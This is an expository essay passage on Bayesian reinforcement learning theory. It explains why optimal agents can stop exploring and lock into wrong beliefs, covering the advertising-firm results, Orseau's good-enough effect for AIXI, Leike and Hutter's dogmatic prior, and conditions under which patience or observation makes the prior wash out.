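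The first of two theorems is local. It concerns a particular wrong belief that forms a Berk–Nash equilibrium, such as the firm's belief in a slope of 0.5. The action must lie inside the permitted range and be the unique best one given the belief, and the average outcome must matter for the payoff. Then, for any γ below 1, there are priors concentrated near that belief under which an optimal agent stays near it for ever with probability arbitrarily close to 1. An agent with such a prior rules nothing out, but it is confident about the average outcome at its usual action and fairly confident about the slope, and it never produces enough evidence to overturn the prior.

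The global theorem applies to every normal prior that leaves both quantities uncertain, including very vague ones. For almost every true combination of intercept and slope that meets similar regularity conditions, an optimal agent's estimate of the slope converges to a wrong value with probability 1. In the advertising example, the conditions exclude only slopes exactly at an end of the permitted range. No policy with a positive chance of learning the truth at regular parameters is optimal, whatever the discount factor below 1.

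The open-minded learner had a 57% chance of learning the right lever's true rate, and it could resolve all its uncertainty by staying with that lever. The firm has two unknowns, and its probability of learning both is zero. It would have to keep repeating at least two different actions for ever, and no optimal agent does this. Kaji and colleagues show the same for a firm restricted to a finite list of actions. If exact ties for the best action have probability zero under the prior, an optimal firm eventually repeats one action for good and never learns the slope.

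### Knowing in advance that one will not learn

The agent in these theorems knows its prior, its model and its policy, so it can apply the global theorem to itself. If regular parameters have probability 1 under its prior, as they do in the advertising example, it is certain from the start that its estimate of the slope will converge to a false value. It follows the policy anyway, because every policy that might reveal the truth has a lower expected discounted payoff.

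The agent's estimate of the slope is wrong with probability 1, but the agent doesn't know in which direction, so it has no better estimate to switch to. It also remains uncertain about the slope, because its posterior converges to a normal distribution with a positive variance. An agent that stops collecting information at that point should give probability zero to its estimate being exactly right, just as a pollster who stops at a thousand interviews should. We therefore can't tell how wrong the agent is from the fact that it is wrong with probability 1.

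Simulations by Kaji and colleagues give some idea of the size of the error. They ran approximately optimal policies on 256 paths of 1,000 steps each, with a discount factor of 0.6. In the advertising example, the true slope was 1. The median final estimate was 0.53 from a concentrated prior with a mean slope of 0.5, and 1.36 from one with a mean of 1.5. Under a third prior, some firms' estimates froze near a wrong slope while other firms kept learning. In a pricing example with a true slope of −1, the median final estimates from two priors were −1.57 and −0.66.

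These firms are very impatient. At γ = 0.6, their effective horizon is only six steps at a tolerance of 5%. The first two advertising priors also start with a slope precision of 4, while the rough calculation above suggests that deliberate experiments stop being worthwhile at about 1.2. The simulations therefore illustrate how a concentrated prior can persist, but they provide little evidence about how far wrong a patient firm with a vague prior would end up.

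The loss of profit is also much smaller than the error in the slope. A firm that sets x equal to its estimate b, when the true slope is 1, loses (1 − b)²/2 per step compared with a firm that knows the slope. For b = 0.53 this is 0.11, and for b = 1.36 it is 0.065, out of a best possible average of 1.5. An error of 47% in the slope costs about 7% of the profit. If advertising pays so well that the best choice is to spend up to the limit, a firm that underestimates the slope but still spends up to the limit loses nothing. It will never correct its estimate, because all its data come from a single level of spending, but correcting it would not increase its profit.

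Kaji and colleagues limit their results to a stable environment in which all the evidence comes from the agent's own choices. They note that outside data, compulsory experiments, competitors' actions or natural variation could change the conclusion. A firm that could see the sales of a rival with a different advertising budget would get its second equation without experimenting, much as the pessimist could have learned about the right lever by watching the open-minded learner play.

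### What infinite patience changes

An agent with γ below 1 stops experimenting too soon to learn the truth, but the limiting case of γ = 1 is qualitatively different. Since undiscounted sums of rewards may be infinite, Kaji and colleagues judge a policy either by its limiting payoff as γ approaches 1 or by its average payoff over increasingly long runs. They prove that a policy is optimal by either measure exactly when its total expected loss, compared with an agent that knows the truth, grows more slowly than the number of steps.

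The firm can keep experimenting forever without lowering its long-run average payoff. Suppose it tries an unusual x at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and otherwise acts on its best estimate. After a million steps it has made a thousand experiments. Their share of the steps shrinks to zero, so any losses from them disappear from the long-run average. The firm still learns the slope, because the number of experiments grows without limit. Any policy reaches the best possible average if its estimates converge to the truth and its actions become optimal for those estimates.

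With discounting, a firm that experiments at step 1,000,000 gives up immediate reward, and that loss counts in full when the firm makes the decision. If it already knows the slope quite precisely, it can expect to gain very little from one more trial, so it stops experimenting. An agent with γ = 0.9999 makes the same comparison as one with γ = 0.6, so it also stops eventually, though later and with an estimate closer to the truth.

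## How can a difference between reference machines be locked in?

The learners who gave up on a lever or a price had priors over only a few kinds of environment. AIXI's prior covers every computable environment, and Marcus Hutter conjectured that AIXI learns to act well in any of them. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) makes this claim precise by comparing the value of the agent's policy with the best value still achievable from its current position. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between these values tends to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over all steps so far tends to zero, so the agent may keep making serious errors as long as they become ever rarer.

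Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010, and his proof covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over this class.

### Why AIXI eventually stops exploring

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a short version of Orseau's proof. In the environment μ, the agent has a safe action that always gives reward 1/2 and an exploratory action that leads to a run of zero rewards before the agent returns to where it started. If the agent explores at step t, the run lasts long enough that the steps after it carry at most 1/t of the discounted weight from step t onward. At γ = 0.9, the run lasts 44 steps if the agent explores at step 100, and 88 steps at step 10,000.

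Suppose the agent explored infinitely often in μ. Whenever it explored at step t, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t, which tends to zero. By on-policy convergence, the agent's own estimate of that value would also tend to zero. But μ is deterministic and consistent with all the data, so its posterior weight never drops below its prior weight w(μ). Under μ, the agent could get 1/2 by staying with the safe action, so it must always expect at least w(μ)/2 from acting as well as it can. This is a contradiction, so there is a step t₀ after which the agent never explores again.

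Now take a second environment, ν, that is identical to μ until t₀, after which the exploratory action always gives a reward of 1. The agent's history in ν is the same as in μ, so it makes the same choices and never discovers the change. It gets 1/2 per step when it could get 1, so the average gap tends to 1/2 and even weak asymptotic optimality fails. This happens even though the agent gave ν a positive weight at the start and never ruled it out. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", in which the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and that more exploration isn't worth the reward it expects to lose.

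Lattimore and Hutter find the result somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploring and exploiting in a principled way. Orseau himself argues in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) that AIXI's behaviour can be suboptimal in this sense and still be the most rational behaviour available.

We learn very little from the proof about when exploration stops. The contradiction can't arise until 1/t is below w(μ)/2, which is after step 2^101 if w(μ) = 2^(−100). A real Bayesian agent might stop exploring far sooner.

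### An agent that tries three times

Cohen and colleagues show how soon this can happen, using an agent with a much smaller set of hypotheses. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Under the hypothesis ν_i, action 1 gives a reward of 0 before step i and 1 from step i onwards. Under ν_∞, action 1 always gives 0. The agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and assigns a prior weight of 1/2 to ν_∞ and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each ν_i.

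Never trying action 1 is worth 0.5, while trying it once, at step 0, is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875. With probability 1/4 the true hypothesis is ν₀ and the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step. Otherwise it loses one reward and then goes back to action 0, for a total value of 0.45. An optimal agent must therefore explore early.

Suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every ν_i with i up to 100, and the posterior probability of ν_∞ rises to 102/103. Another attempt would then be worth at most

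(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

even if we assume that the agent would get the maximum reward for ever under every other hypothesis. That is less than 0.5, so it takes action 0. Since action 0 pays 1/2 under every hypothesis, the result leaves the posterior unchanged, and the agent makes the same choice at every later step.

Cohen and colleagues don't work out the optimal policy, but the example is simple enough to solve. The agent tries action 1 at steps 1, 7 and 106. If all three attempts fail, it never tries again. If the true environment is ν₁₀₀₀, it will miss half the available reward from step 1,000 onwards. The learner who abandoned the better lever did so after an unlucky run, but nothing in this example is random, so the agent's loss isn't due to luck.

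A change of prior would have saved it. Call this agent A, with mixture ξ_A, and let agent B have the mixture

ξ_B = ½ ν₁₀₀₀ + ½ ξ_A.

If B hasn't discovered the reward for action 1 by step 1,000, it still gives ν₁₀₀₀ a probability of at least 1/2. Trying action 1 is then worth at least 0.725, so B tries it and receives 1 forever. A and B hardly differ as predictors of the same data, since B's total log loss is never more than 1 bit above A's, and A's is never more than 20 bits above B's. But when they act in ν₁₀₀₀, B ends up permanently receiving twice A's reward.

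### The dogmatic prior

B's prior favours one particular environment, ν₁₀₀₀, but Leike and Hutter prove that changing the reference machine can control an agent's behaviour from its first action and in almost any environment. They show that for any computable policy π, some universal prior makes AIXI follow π, whereas Orseau shows that for any prior, there is an environment in which the agent fails.

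Start with any universal mixture ξ and a small number ε. Define an environment ν that produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ for as long as the agent's actions agree with π. If the agent ever deviates, ν pays 0 from that step on, for ever. A program can approach ν from below, because it can approach ξ from below and compute π, so ν belongs to the class of hypotheses. The new mixture is

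ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ.

This mixture is still universal, since it gives every hypothesis at least ε/2 times its weight in ξ. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior because the prospect of endless zero reward makes AIXI follow π as if it were an ideology.

Suppose the agent has followed π so far and has the history h. Then ν(h) = ξ(h), so the posterior probability of ν is

½ ν(h) / [½ ν(h) + (ε/2) ξ(h)] = 1/(1 + ε).

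The history has cancelled out, so however long the agent follows π, the odds between ν and ξ stay at 1 to ε, as they did for the two hypotheses about the lever in the locked room.

The agent now compares two choices:

- If it continues with π, then ν and ξ agree about what will happen, so the expected value is V(π, ξ, h), the same as under the original mixture.
- If it deviates, it expects nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ. The second possibility has probability ε/(1 + ε), so the deviation is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

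Whenever V(π, ξ, h) is greater than ε, the action that π prescribes is therefore the only optimal one.

### Eleven bits for a predictor, everything for an agent

If ε = 1/1024, the agent is 99.9% sure that it would lose all future reward by deviating from π, and it values any deviation at no more than 1/1025.

As a predictor, ξ′ does almost as well as ξ. Since ε/2 = 2^(−11), ξ′ gives every history at least 2^(−11) times the probability that ξ gives it, so its total log loss exceeds that of ξ by at most 11 bits, whatever the data and actions. The two mixtures make identical conditional forecasts along π. Away from π, nearly all the extra loss comes from the first non-zero reward after a deviation, which adds about 10 bits more to the loss of ξ′ than to that of ξ. That reward also rules out ν, and from then on ξ′ forecasts exactly as ξ does. A single deviation could therefore correct the agent's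 dogmatic belief, but the agent has no reason to deviate.

Other values of ε show how cheaply a predictor can carry such a dogma.

| ε | Most that ξ′ can lose to ξ as a predictor | Posterior probability of ν along π | Most that a deviation can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3 bits | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1/16 | 5 bits | 0.94 | 0.059 |
| 1/1024 | 11 bits | 0.999 | 0.00098 |
| 1/1,048,576 | 21 bits | 0.999999 | 0.00000095 |

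We can build two reference machines this way from the same ξ, one around the policy "always pull the left lever" and the other around "always pull the right lever". An AIXI based on each machine faces its own copy of the two levers. While the condition holds, the first agent pulls left and averages 0.5, and the second pulls right and averages 0.7. Each learns to predict its own lever correctly but remains 99.9% sure that touching the other would bring ruin. The second agent acts optimally, but only because its dogma happens to favour the better lever.

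On-policy convergence helps to keep the dogma in place. If always pulling left really earns 0.5, then ξ's estimate of that policy's value tends to 0.5 with probability one, so from some point on it stays above ε and the condition holds. The condition can fail only early on, while the estimate is very low. A smaller ε makes this less likely, and because the estimate is never exactly zero, we can make the probability of any failure as small as we like by choosing ε small enough. Each halving of ε adds only one bit to the predictor's maximum loss.

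The first, dogmatic agent ends up on the same lever as the pessimist with the Beta(1,9) prior. A sufficiently patient pessimist would try the right lever, because the information could increase its reward over a long future. Patience doesn't help the dogmatic agent, because the ceiling of ε/(1 + ε) already allows for the maximum reward at every future step and so applies at every discount factor. But one successful pull of the right lever would change the dogmatic agent's mind, whereas the pessimist would need to see about twenty pulls.

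### Giving wrong answers on purpose

The same construction can make AIXI predict badly even when it is rewarded for predicting well. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it guesses correctly and 0 otherwise. If the dogmatic prior is built around a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing.

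A difference between reference machines can be locked in even when the mixture predicts the next bit almost perfectly. The agent may know which bit is coming and still announce the other one, because it believes that a correct answer at the wrong moment would end all its rewards.

Hutter's earlier bound on the losses of a decision-maker who relies on a mixture doesn't rule out this kind of lock-in. The bound applies when the decision-maker knows how each decision and symbol determine the loss, and when decisions have no effect on later data. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can assume that the choice won't change the weather. AIXI can't make that kind of assumption, because its class includes environments in which a guess affects everything that follows.

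Leike and Hutter point out that in bandit problems, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI pulling any one lever that has a non-zero expected reward. In environments with several states, it can keep the agent in any loop that gives some reward.

### What breaks the hold

The dogma stops constraining the agent if following π looks nearly worthless, because the agent then has little to lose by trying something else. Suppose ξ's estimate for the left lever behaved like the open-minded learner's forecast, which is 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. With ε = 1/1024, the estimate would fall below ε only after 1,023 failures in a row. A participant in the forum discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* describes an AIXI whose dogma is to keep printing "I am stupid". Its owners could eventually stop it by giving it no reward. But if ε is small enough, an occasional accidental reward,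 say from a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the hardware, might keep it printing.

A very short horizon can also prevent lock-in. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about the next reward. An agent with a long horizon accepts π's wrong guesses because it expects π to earn about a third of the maximum over time, but an agent with a horizon of one step has no later rewards to lose. When π prescribes a guess that is almost certainly wrong, this agent expects almost nothing from following π, so it gives the other answer. If that answer earns a reward, the result refutes ν.

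This escape works only if some of π's steps look bad in themselves. It wouldn't work for the agent that always pulls the left lever. That agent expects an immediate reward of about 0.5 from the left lever, while under ν the right lever gives 0 from the first pull, so the agent stays on the left even with a horizon of one step.

### How contrived is the machine?

A reference machine with a built-in threat seems like one nobody would choose, and Leike and Hutter agree that such machines should count as unnatural. But it is harder to define "natural" in a way that excludes them.

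The usual suggestion is that short interpreters should connect a natural machine with other sensible machines. Let U be the ordinary machine and U′ the dogmatic one. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds for the interpreters in both directions. To run U on U′ takes at most −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 10 bits for ε = 1/1024. To run U′ on U takes at most

K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant,

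where each K is a program length on U. For a policy as simple as "always pull left" and a number as simple as 1/1024, the terms that depend on the dogma are small. The constant is unknown, so we can't put a total on this second bound, but nothing in it requires a long program. A rule that accepted machines within a few hundred bits of U in both directions might well accept U′.

A much stricter rule would limit the damage from this construction. If U had to run on U′ with an interpreter of at most 3 bits, ε could not be below 1/8, and an agent that expected less than 1/8 from π could stop following it. But the levers give rewards far above 1/8, so a dogma about them would still lock the agent in. Any such rule also requires someone to choose U first, and Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the original problem to the choice of U.

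U′ is odd because it gives "deviating from π leads to ruin" a much higher probability than "deviating from π leads to bliss". On an ordinary machine, these two hypotheses presumably have programs of similar length, so neither has much more influence than the other. Participants in the forum discussion similarly argue that hypotheses about ruin are possible on any machine, and that the trouble comes from making them artificially probable. Several of them expect an ordinary programming language, chosen without this problem in mind, to be safe, but they acknowledge that nobody has proved it.

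The construction also works outside the universal class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adapts it to classes that don't contain their own mixture by pairing each environment with a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows π but gives no reward after the agent deviates. The new prior moves most of each environment's weight to its copy. The same reweighting works for any class that contains the copies.

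### Why AIXI has no invariance theorem

Changing the reference machine alters the probability a predictor assigns to any string by at most a constant factor. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every choice.

Under a comparable theorem for AIXI, changing the machine would reduce the agent's total reward by at most a fixed amount, or at least the loss per step would shrink toward zero. The two dogmatic agents at the levers are a counterexample to both. While their dogmas hold, their average rewards differ by 0.2 per pull, which comes to 200,000 over a million pulls, and the difference per pull never shrinks. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI without further assumptions about the machine.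 They also say that without these assumptions, there is no guarantee that AIXI will succeed even in restricted settings such as bandits or sequence prediction.

The mixtures inside these agents still differ by at most a constant factor, but an agent ranks actions by their expected reward, and a constant factor can reverse the ranking. If the right lever has a value of 0.7 under ξ but ξ has a posterior weight of only 1/1025, the agent pulls the left lever and never sees the data that would correct the weights.

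One way to supply the missing assumption would be to find a privileged machine. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to do this. Müller considered a random process that moves from one universal machine to another, with higher probability when the interpreter between them is short. He looked for a stationary distribution, meaning long-run probabilities that the process would leave unchanged. Such a distribution would give more weight to machines that are easy to simulate, but none exists.

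Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice of machine either. Young studies a learner that puts a prior on the machines and mixes their predictions. If that prior includes every universal machine, the possible mixtures are exactly the priors that single universal machines provide, and the weights on the machines determine which one results. Young infers that a class of natural machines, if one exists, can't allow arbitrary weights.

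Even a satisfactory definition of "natural" would not make AIXI independent of its machine. It would exclude the dogmatic priors, but Orseau's theorem applies to every universal prior, including the most natural one. In μ, each agent with such a prior explores for the last time at a step that depends partly on its prior. Suppose two agents have equally natural machines, but the second stops exploring later than the first, and the exploratory action begins to give a reward of 1 just before the second agent's last attempt. Only the second agent then finds the reward.

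## When does the prior wash out for agents too?

Each case of lock-in so far has depended on the agent seeing only the results of its own actions, having to give up too much reward to explore, or not looking far enough ahead. If the situation changes in the right way, the prior's influence on behaviour fades, much as it does for predictors.

### Seeing the results of both levers

Suppose that at every step a screen shows the reward each lever would have given, whichever one the learner pulls. The pessimist still starts on the left lever, but it also sees the right lever's results. After about 20 results it switches, just as it would have after watching the open-minded learner play. By then it has lost about 20 × 0.2 = 4 units of reward because of its bad prior, and it will lose very little more. Both learners see the same data whatever they do, so the merging theorems apply to them as they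 do to predictors.

An agent that earns reward by guessing the next symbol of a sequence is in the same position as a Bayesian predictor if it sees the symbol whether or not it guessed right. It can't gain information by giving up reward, so its best action is the one with the highest expected immediate reward. Hutter's earlier bound on the losses of a decision-maker who relies on a mixture therefore also applies to this agent.

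The agent's class of hypotheses, unlike AIXI's, must contain only environments in which guesses don't affect the sequence and rewards follow a known rule. This excludes an environment that gives zero reward forever after one correct guess, so no choice of prior weights can make the agent act to avoid it.

### Recoverable mistakes and a growing horizon

An agent that sees only the results of its own actions has to explore. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), calls a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class. He proved that if such a policy exists, the Bayesian agent is also self-optimising, and so explores enough, under any prior that gives every environment in the class a positive weight.

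In the simplest version, the agent knows that it will live for m steps and maximises its total expected reward without discounting. The theorem compares agents with longer and longer lives. By the "loss" of a policy in an environment, we mean the best achievable total reward there minus the policy's own expected total. Then

w(μ) · (Bayesian agent's loss in μ) ≤ Σ w(ν) · (Bayesian agent's loss in ν) ≤ Σ w(ν) · (self-optimising policy's loss in ν).

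The first inequality holds because losses are never negative, so adding the other environments cannot reduce the total. The second holds because the Bayesian agent by definition maximises the weighted average of reward, so no policy has a smaller weighted average loss. Dividing by m turns each loss into a loss per step. The self-optimising policy's loss per step tends to zero in every environment, so the weighted average on the right also tends to zero. The Bayesian agent's loss per step in μ is at most that average divided by w(μ). Since w(μ) is a fixed positive number, this loss tends to zero too.

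As in the dominance inequality, the proof keeps the term for the true environment and drops the rest. But this bound contains 1/w, where the predictor's bound contains ln(1/w). For a prior weight w of 2^(−100), 1/w is about 10^30, while ln(1/w) is about 69. The prior's influence still fades for the agent, but the guarantee is far weaker.

The theorem is useful only if someone can show that a self-optimising policy exists. Hutter does this for ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, each observation is called a state, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The process is ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. A city of one-way streets is ergodic if drivers can get from anywhere to anywhere else, but one car park with no exit would make it non-ergodic.

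In an ergodic process with finitely many states, an agent that acts for m steps can choose its first k actions at random, estimate the effects of its actions, and then do whatever is best according to those estimates. The random phase lowers the average reward by at most about k/m, and errors in the estimates lower it by about 1/√k. With k = m^(2/3), both losses are of order m^(−1/3). If m is a million, the agent acts at random for 10,000 steps, or 1% of the total, and its estimates are off by something like 1%. Acting at random is enough because it eventually leads to every state, and because the time needed to recover from a mistake doesn't depend on m.

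For a finite class, the Bayesian agent's shortfall in average reward is then at most a constant times m^(−1/3)/w(μ). If the constant is 1 and the true environment has a prior weight of 1/2, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1% takes 8 million steps. If the weight is 1/1024, it takes about 10^15. A real Bayesian agent would probably do far better, since it can explore more cleverly than an agent that acts at random.

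Hutter also proves a version for a single agent with no fixed lifespan, provided its effective horizon grows without limit as it ages. For example, if the reward at step k has weight 1/k², the agent's horizon at a tolerance of 5% is about 19 times its age, so at step 100 it looks 1,900 steps ahead. The proof uses the posterior weight of the truth in place of the prior weight, so Hutter has to show that this posterior weight doesn't shrink to zero. He uses a martingale argument like the one behind the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Geometric discounting fails the condition because the horizon never grows, which fits the earlier finding that learning can stay incomplete at any fixed γ below 1.

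A bandit is an ergodic process with a single state, so the theorem applies to the lever example. Strictly, the theorem requires a countable list of possible success rates, such as all fractions between 0 and 1, but Hutter notes that most of his results extend to priors with densities under mild conditions. With a growing horizon, even the pessimist would eventually find the right lever worth trying.

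Orseau's counterexample shows that being able to return from any mistake isn't enough for the prior to wash out. In it, the return takes longer the later the agent explores, so it always uses up nearly all of the agent's horizon. In a finite ergodic process, the expected return time is fixed, so it becomes negligible as the horizon grows.

### Levers without discounting

Suppose now that both levers are unknown and have the same prior. According to Jacko, Frank Kelly found in 1981 that, under a technical condition on the prior, the optimal rule given by the Gittins index no longer involves the prior as γ approaches 1. The agent pulls the lever with the fewest failures so far and breaks ties by choosing the one with more successes.

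Most successes have no effect under this rule because a very patient learner cares mainly about how good a lever might still be. Under a Beta(α, β) prior, the density near p = 1 behaves like (1 − p)^(β−1). Successes add to α and hardly affect this expression, while each failure adds 1 to β and makes very high success rates less plausible.

If the levers have different priors, a Bayesian version of the rule that Jacko describes also counts the failures built into the priors. With Beta(1,1) on one lever and Beta(1,9) on the other, the learner pulls the first lever until it has failed eight times before considering the second. The difference between the priors therefore delays the learner from trying the second lever but doesn't make it neglect that lever permanently.

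A learner who followed this rule forever would learn both levers' success rates but earn less than the better lever alone would give. If both levers sometimes fail, the one being pulled eventually has more failures than the other, so the learner keeps returning to both. With success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, keeping the failures equal means pulling the better lever about 5 times for every 3 pulls of the worse one. The average reward is then 0.625, compared with 0.7 for always pulling the better lever.

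For γ slightly below 1, the optimal policy avoids this loss. Kelly describes it as starting with the fewest-failures rule to gather information, then moving further and further from that rule, and finally settling on one lever for good. The closer γ is to 1, the longer the learner gathers information, and the less its final choice depends on the prior or on early luck. A learner that doesn't discount at all, like the infinitely patient advertising firm, never needs to settle.

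### Patience with an ordinary discount factor

At any fixed γ below 1, an agent may settle on a worse action for good. The resulting loss, averaged over the agent's own prior, shrinks as γ approaches 1, which follows fairly directly from the agent being optimal. But this average can be small even when the loss is large in cases that the prior makes unlikely. The pessimist, for instance, puts very little probability on success rates near 0.7.

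Fudenberg and He give conditions under which the damage vanishes for every possible truth at once. Their agent chooses among finitely many actions and learns about finitely many "sources". Each source produces one of finitely many outcomes, with fixed probabilities the agent doesn't know. Each action has a known tree of events, in which the outcome of one source may determine which source comes next, and each path ends in a known payoff. The agent sees the whole path taken.

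In an ordinary bandit, each lever has its own source, but in the general model actions can share sources, so the agent can learn about one action by taking another. For example, a commuter who drives over a bridge learns something about every route that uses it.

The condition on the prior starts from the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Let θ stand for all the unknown probabilities together. The prior density must have the form

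prior density(θ) = f(θ) · product of one Dirichlet density for each source, with 0 < c₁ ≤ f(θ) ≤ c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are fixed numbers. The Dirichlet densities treat the sources as independent, while f allows beliefs about different sources to be linked, though only to a limited extent. The open-minded learner and the pessimist both satisfy the condition with f = 1. A prior for two levers with density 1 + ½(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) also satisfies it, because this function stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The forecaster who ruled out all success rates above 0.6 does not, since f would have to be zero there.

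Regret measures how much the agent loses compared with someone who knows θ:

regret(θ) = expected value of (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · (best expected payoff under θ − expected payoff of the action taken at step t).

By Theorem 1 in their paper, the largest regret over all θ tends to zero as γ approaches 1. This holds for every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties, and for extreme cases such as a lever that never fails. At any particular γ, the agent may still settle on a worse action for ever. But when γ is high enough, either this is unlikely, the loss is small, or the loss affects only a small share of discounted time.

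If the right lever always pays, the pessimist's regret is 0.5 at every γ below the earlier threshold of 0.99976. The theorem implies that the regret falls to nearly zero for high enough γ, but gives no sharp estimate of how high γ must be.

For patience to overcome the prior, the prior has to stay fixed while patience grows. A high enough γ will make a learner with any given Beta prior try the right lever, but for any given γ, some Beta prior is pessimistic enough to keep the learner away from it forever. Leike and Hutter construct a case in which AIXI's prior depends on its lifespan. On their machine, every program begins with m extra bits, which scramble the agent's first m actions. All the scramblings have equal weight, so the expected percepts over those m steps don't depend on what the agent does. An AIXI that lives for m steps is therefore indifferent between all policies. This doesn't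 hold if the agent lives longer on the same machine.

### How the proof works

Fudenberg and He first compare the optimal agent with a simple policy that tries every action m times and then sticks with the one that did best. The trials lose at most a constant times m in reward. Afterwards, the expected loss from possibly having picked the wrong action is about 1/√m per step over a horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Setting m = H^(2/3) balances the two losses, as in Hutter's proof, and makes the total loss of order H^(2/3). The optimal agent must do at least as well as this policy in expectation under its own beliefs.

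This bound is an average over the agent's beliefs, and the condition on the prior connects it to the truth. The condition guarantees, with probability as close to 1 as we like, that the agent's posterior always gives at least a fixed probability to values near the truth, whatever actions the agent takes. An action that is bad under the truth is also fairly bad under these nearby values. If the agent expected to take such an action often, it would expect a large loss, which the bound rules out.

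The remaining difficulty is that the agent's expectation of how often it will take bad actions may differ from how often it really does. Fudenberg and He divide time into stretches of at most H steps and end a stretch early if the count of any outcome has roughly doubled. Within a stretch, the agent's forecasts are almost exact for the sources it has sampled heavily. For the others, the true probability of what happens exceeds the probability the agent gave it by a factor of order at most H^(1/6). The expected number of bad actions in a stretch is then of order at most

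H^(2/3) · H^(1/6) = H^(5/6).

As a fraction of H steps, this is H^(−1/6), which tends to zero very slowly. With a horizon of a million steps, it is still 0.1, ignoring constants.

### Two routes to work

If γ changes only how the agent behaves, it is enough for regret to vanish separately at each fixed truth. But when many people learn at once, their patience can also change what they are learning about, so Fudenberg and He need a single bound that holds for every truth.

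In one of their examples, a large population of commuters chooses between two routes each day. Route B always has a half-hour delay. Route A has a one-hour delay with probability x and otherwise no delay, where x is the share of commuters who use it. Commuters see delays only on the route they take. Each day, newcomers replace some of the commuters. Every newcomer has the prior Beta(3,1) for the probability of a delay on route A, and so expects a 45-minute delay there.

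The discount factor γ combines patience with the chance of staying in the population. If γ is below 1/3, nobody ever tries route A. Even if every later trip had no delay, starting with route A would give an expected discounted delay of (1 − γ) · 45 minutes, which is more than the 30 minutes from always taking route B. Route A never has a delay because nobody uses it, but nobody finds this out.

A more patient newcomer could try route A three times and stay with it only if none of the trips is delayed. Under the prior, this happens with probability 1/20, and it would lower the estimated probability of a delay to 3/7. When γ is above about 0.995, this plan is better than always taking route B, so every newcomer starts with route A. As γ approaches 1, the share of commuters on route A approaches one half, where the two routes have the same average delay. The true probability of a delay rises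 from 0 to 1/2, although neither the roads nor the prior has changed.

The commuters as a group are no better off, because the average delay is 30 minutes whether they all take route B or divide equally between the routes. The average is lowest, at 26.25 minutes, when a quarter of them take route A. A fixed toll on route A equivalent to 15 minutes of delay would lead patient commuters to divide this way, but very impatient ones would still all take route B.

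The same theorem underlies the earlier result that play approaches a Nash equilibrium as players become patient and long-lived. A population's average loss relative to a best response equals regret computed with the survival probability instead of the discount factor. This loss vanishes whatever the opponents do, so in the limit every population plays a best response. When players are impatient, mistaken beliefs can support a self-confirming equilibrium that isn't Nash, but they can't in this limit.

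Regret can be calculated with a different discount factor from the agent's, as long as the horizon it implies isn't a vanishing fraction of the agent's horizon. Fudenberg and He use an example to show what goes wrong otherwise, in which a seller is far less patient than the buyer. The seller offers a worthless product at a price of 1/2, and the very patient buyer keeps buying it to find out whether it is any good. By the time the buyer gives up, the seller has earned nearly all the profit it cares about.

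### Priors that patience can't overcome

A prior can rule nothing out and still keep an agent on the worse action, however patient the agent is. Fudenberg and He show this with two arms that pay 0, 1/2 or 1. The agent gives probability 9/10 to the hypothesis that arm A always pays 1/2 and arm B always pays 0. It spreads the remaining 1/10 evenly over all pairs of reward distributions. In fact, A always pays 1/2 and B always pays 1.

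Every optimal policy chooses A forever, for any discount factor below 1. Knowing whether B is good would help the agent, but it believes it can wait for a safer clue. A single reward of 0 or 1 from A would refute the gloomy hypothesis, and the agent could then try B without the risk that hypothesis posed.

If the gloomy hypothesis is true, waiting for the clue instead of trying B now gains the agent at least (1 − γ)/2. If it is false, waiting loses at most (1 − γ) times the expected number of steps until the clue, which is 2 under the evenly spread part of the prior. Weighted by the prior, waiting gains at least 0.45(1 − γ) and loses at most 0.20(1 − γ). Greater patience reduces the relative loss from trying B, but it reduces the loss from waiting in the same proportion, so waiting remains better however patient the agent is.

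The agent never sees the clue, because A gives a reward of 1/2 every time. Each such reward raises the probability the agent assigns to the gloomy hypothesis, from 0.9 at the start to 0.998 after ten steps. The same problem arises if A very occasionally gives a different reward, because the wait for one can be longer than the agent's horizon. If the agent's beliefs about the two arms were independent, A's rewards would give it no information about B, so it would have no reason to wait.

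This prior has an atom, a single point with positive probability. The three-player game mentioned earlier shows that priors without atoms can fail too. The first two players can each take a safe payoff of 0.4 or gamble on whether the third player later chooses 0 or 1. The first player's gamble pays the chosen number, and the second player's pays 1 minus that number. The expected values of the two gambles sum to 1, so at least one of them is worth 0.5 or more. At least one player would therefore do better by gambling, so no Nash equilibrium has both playing safe.

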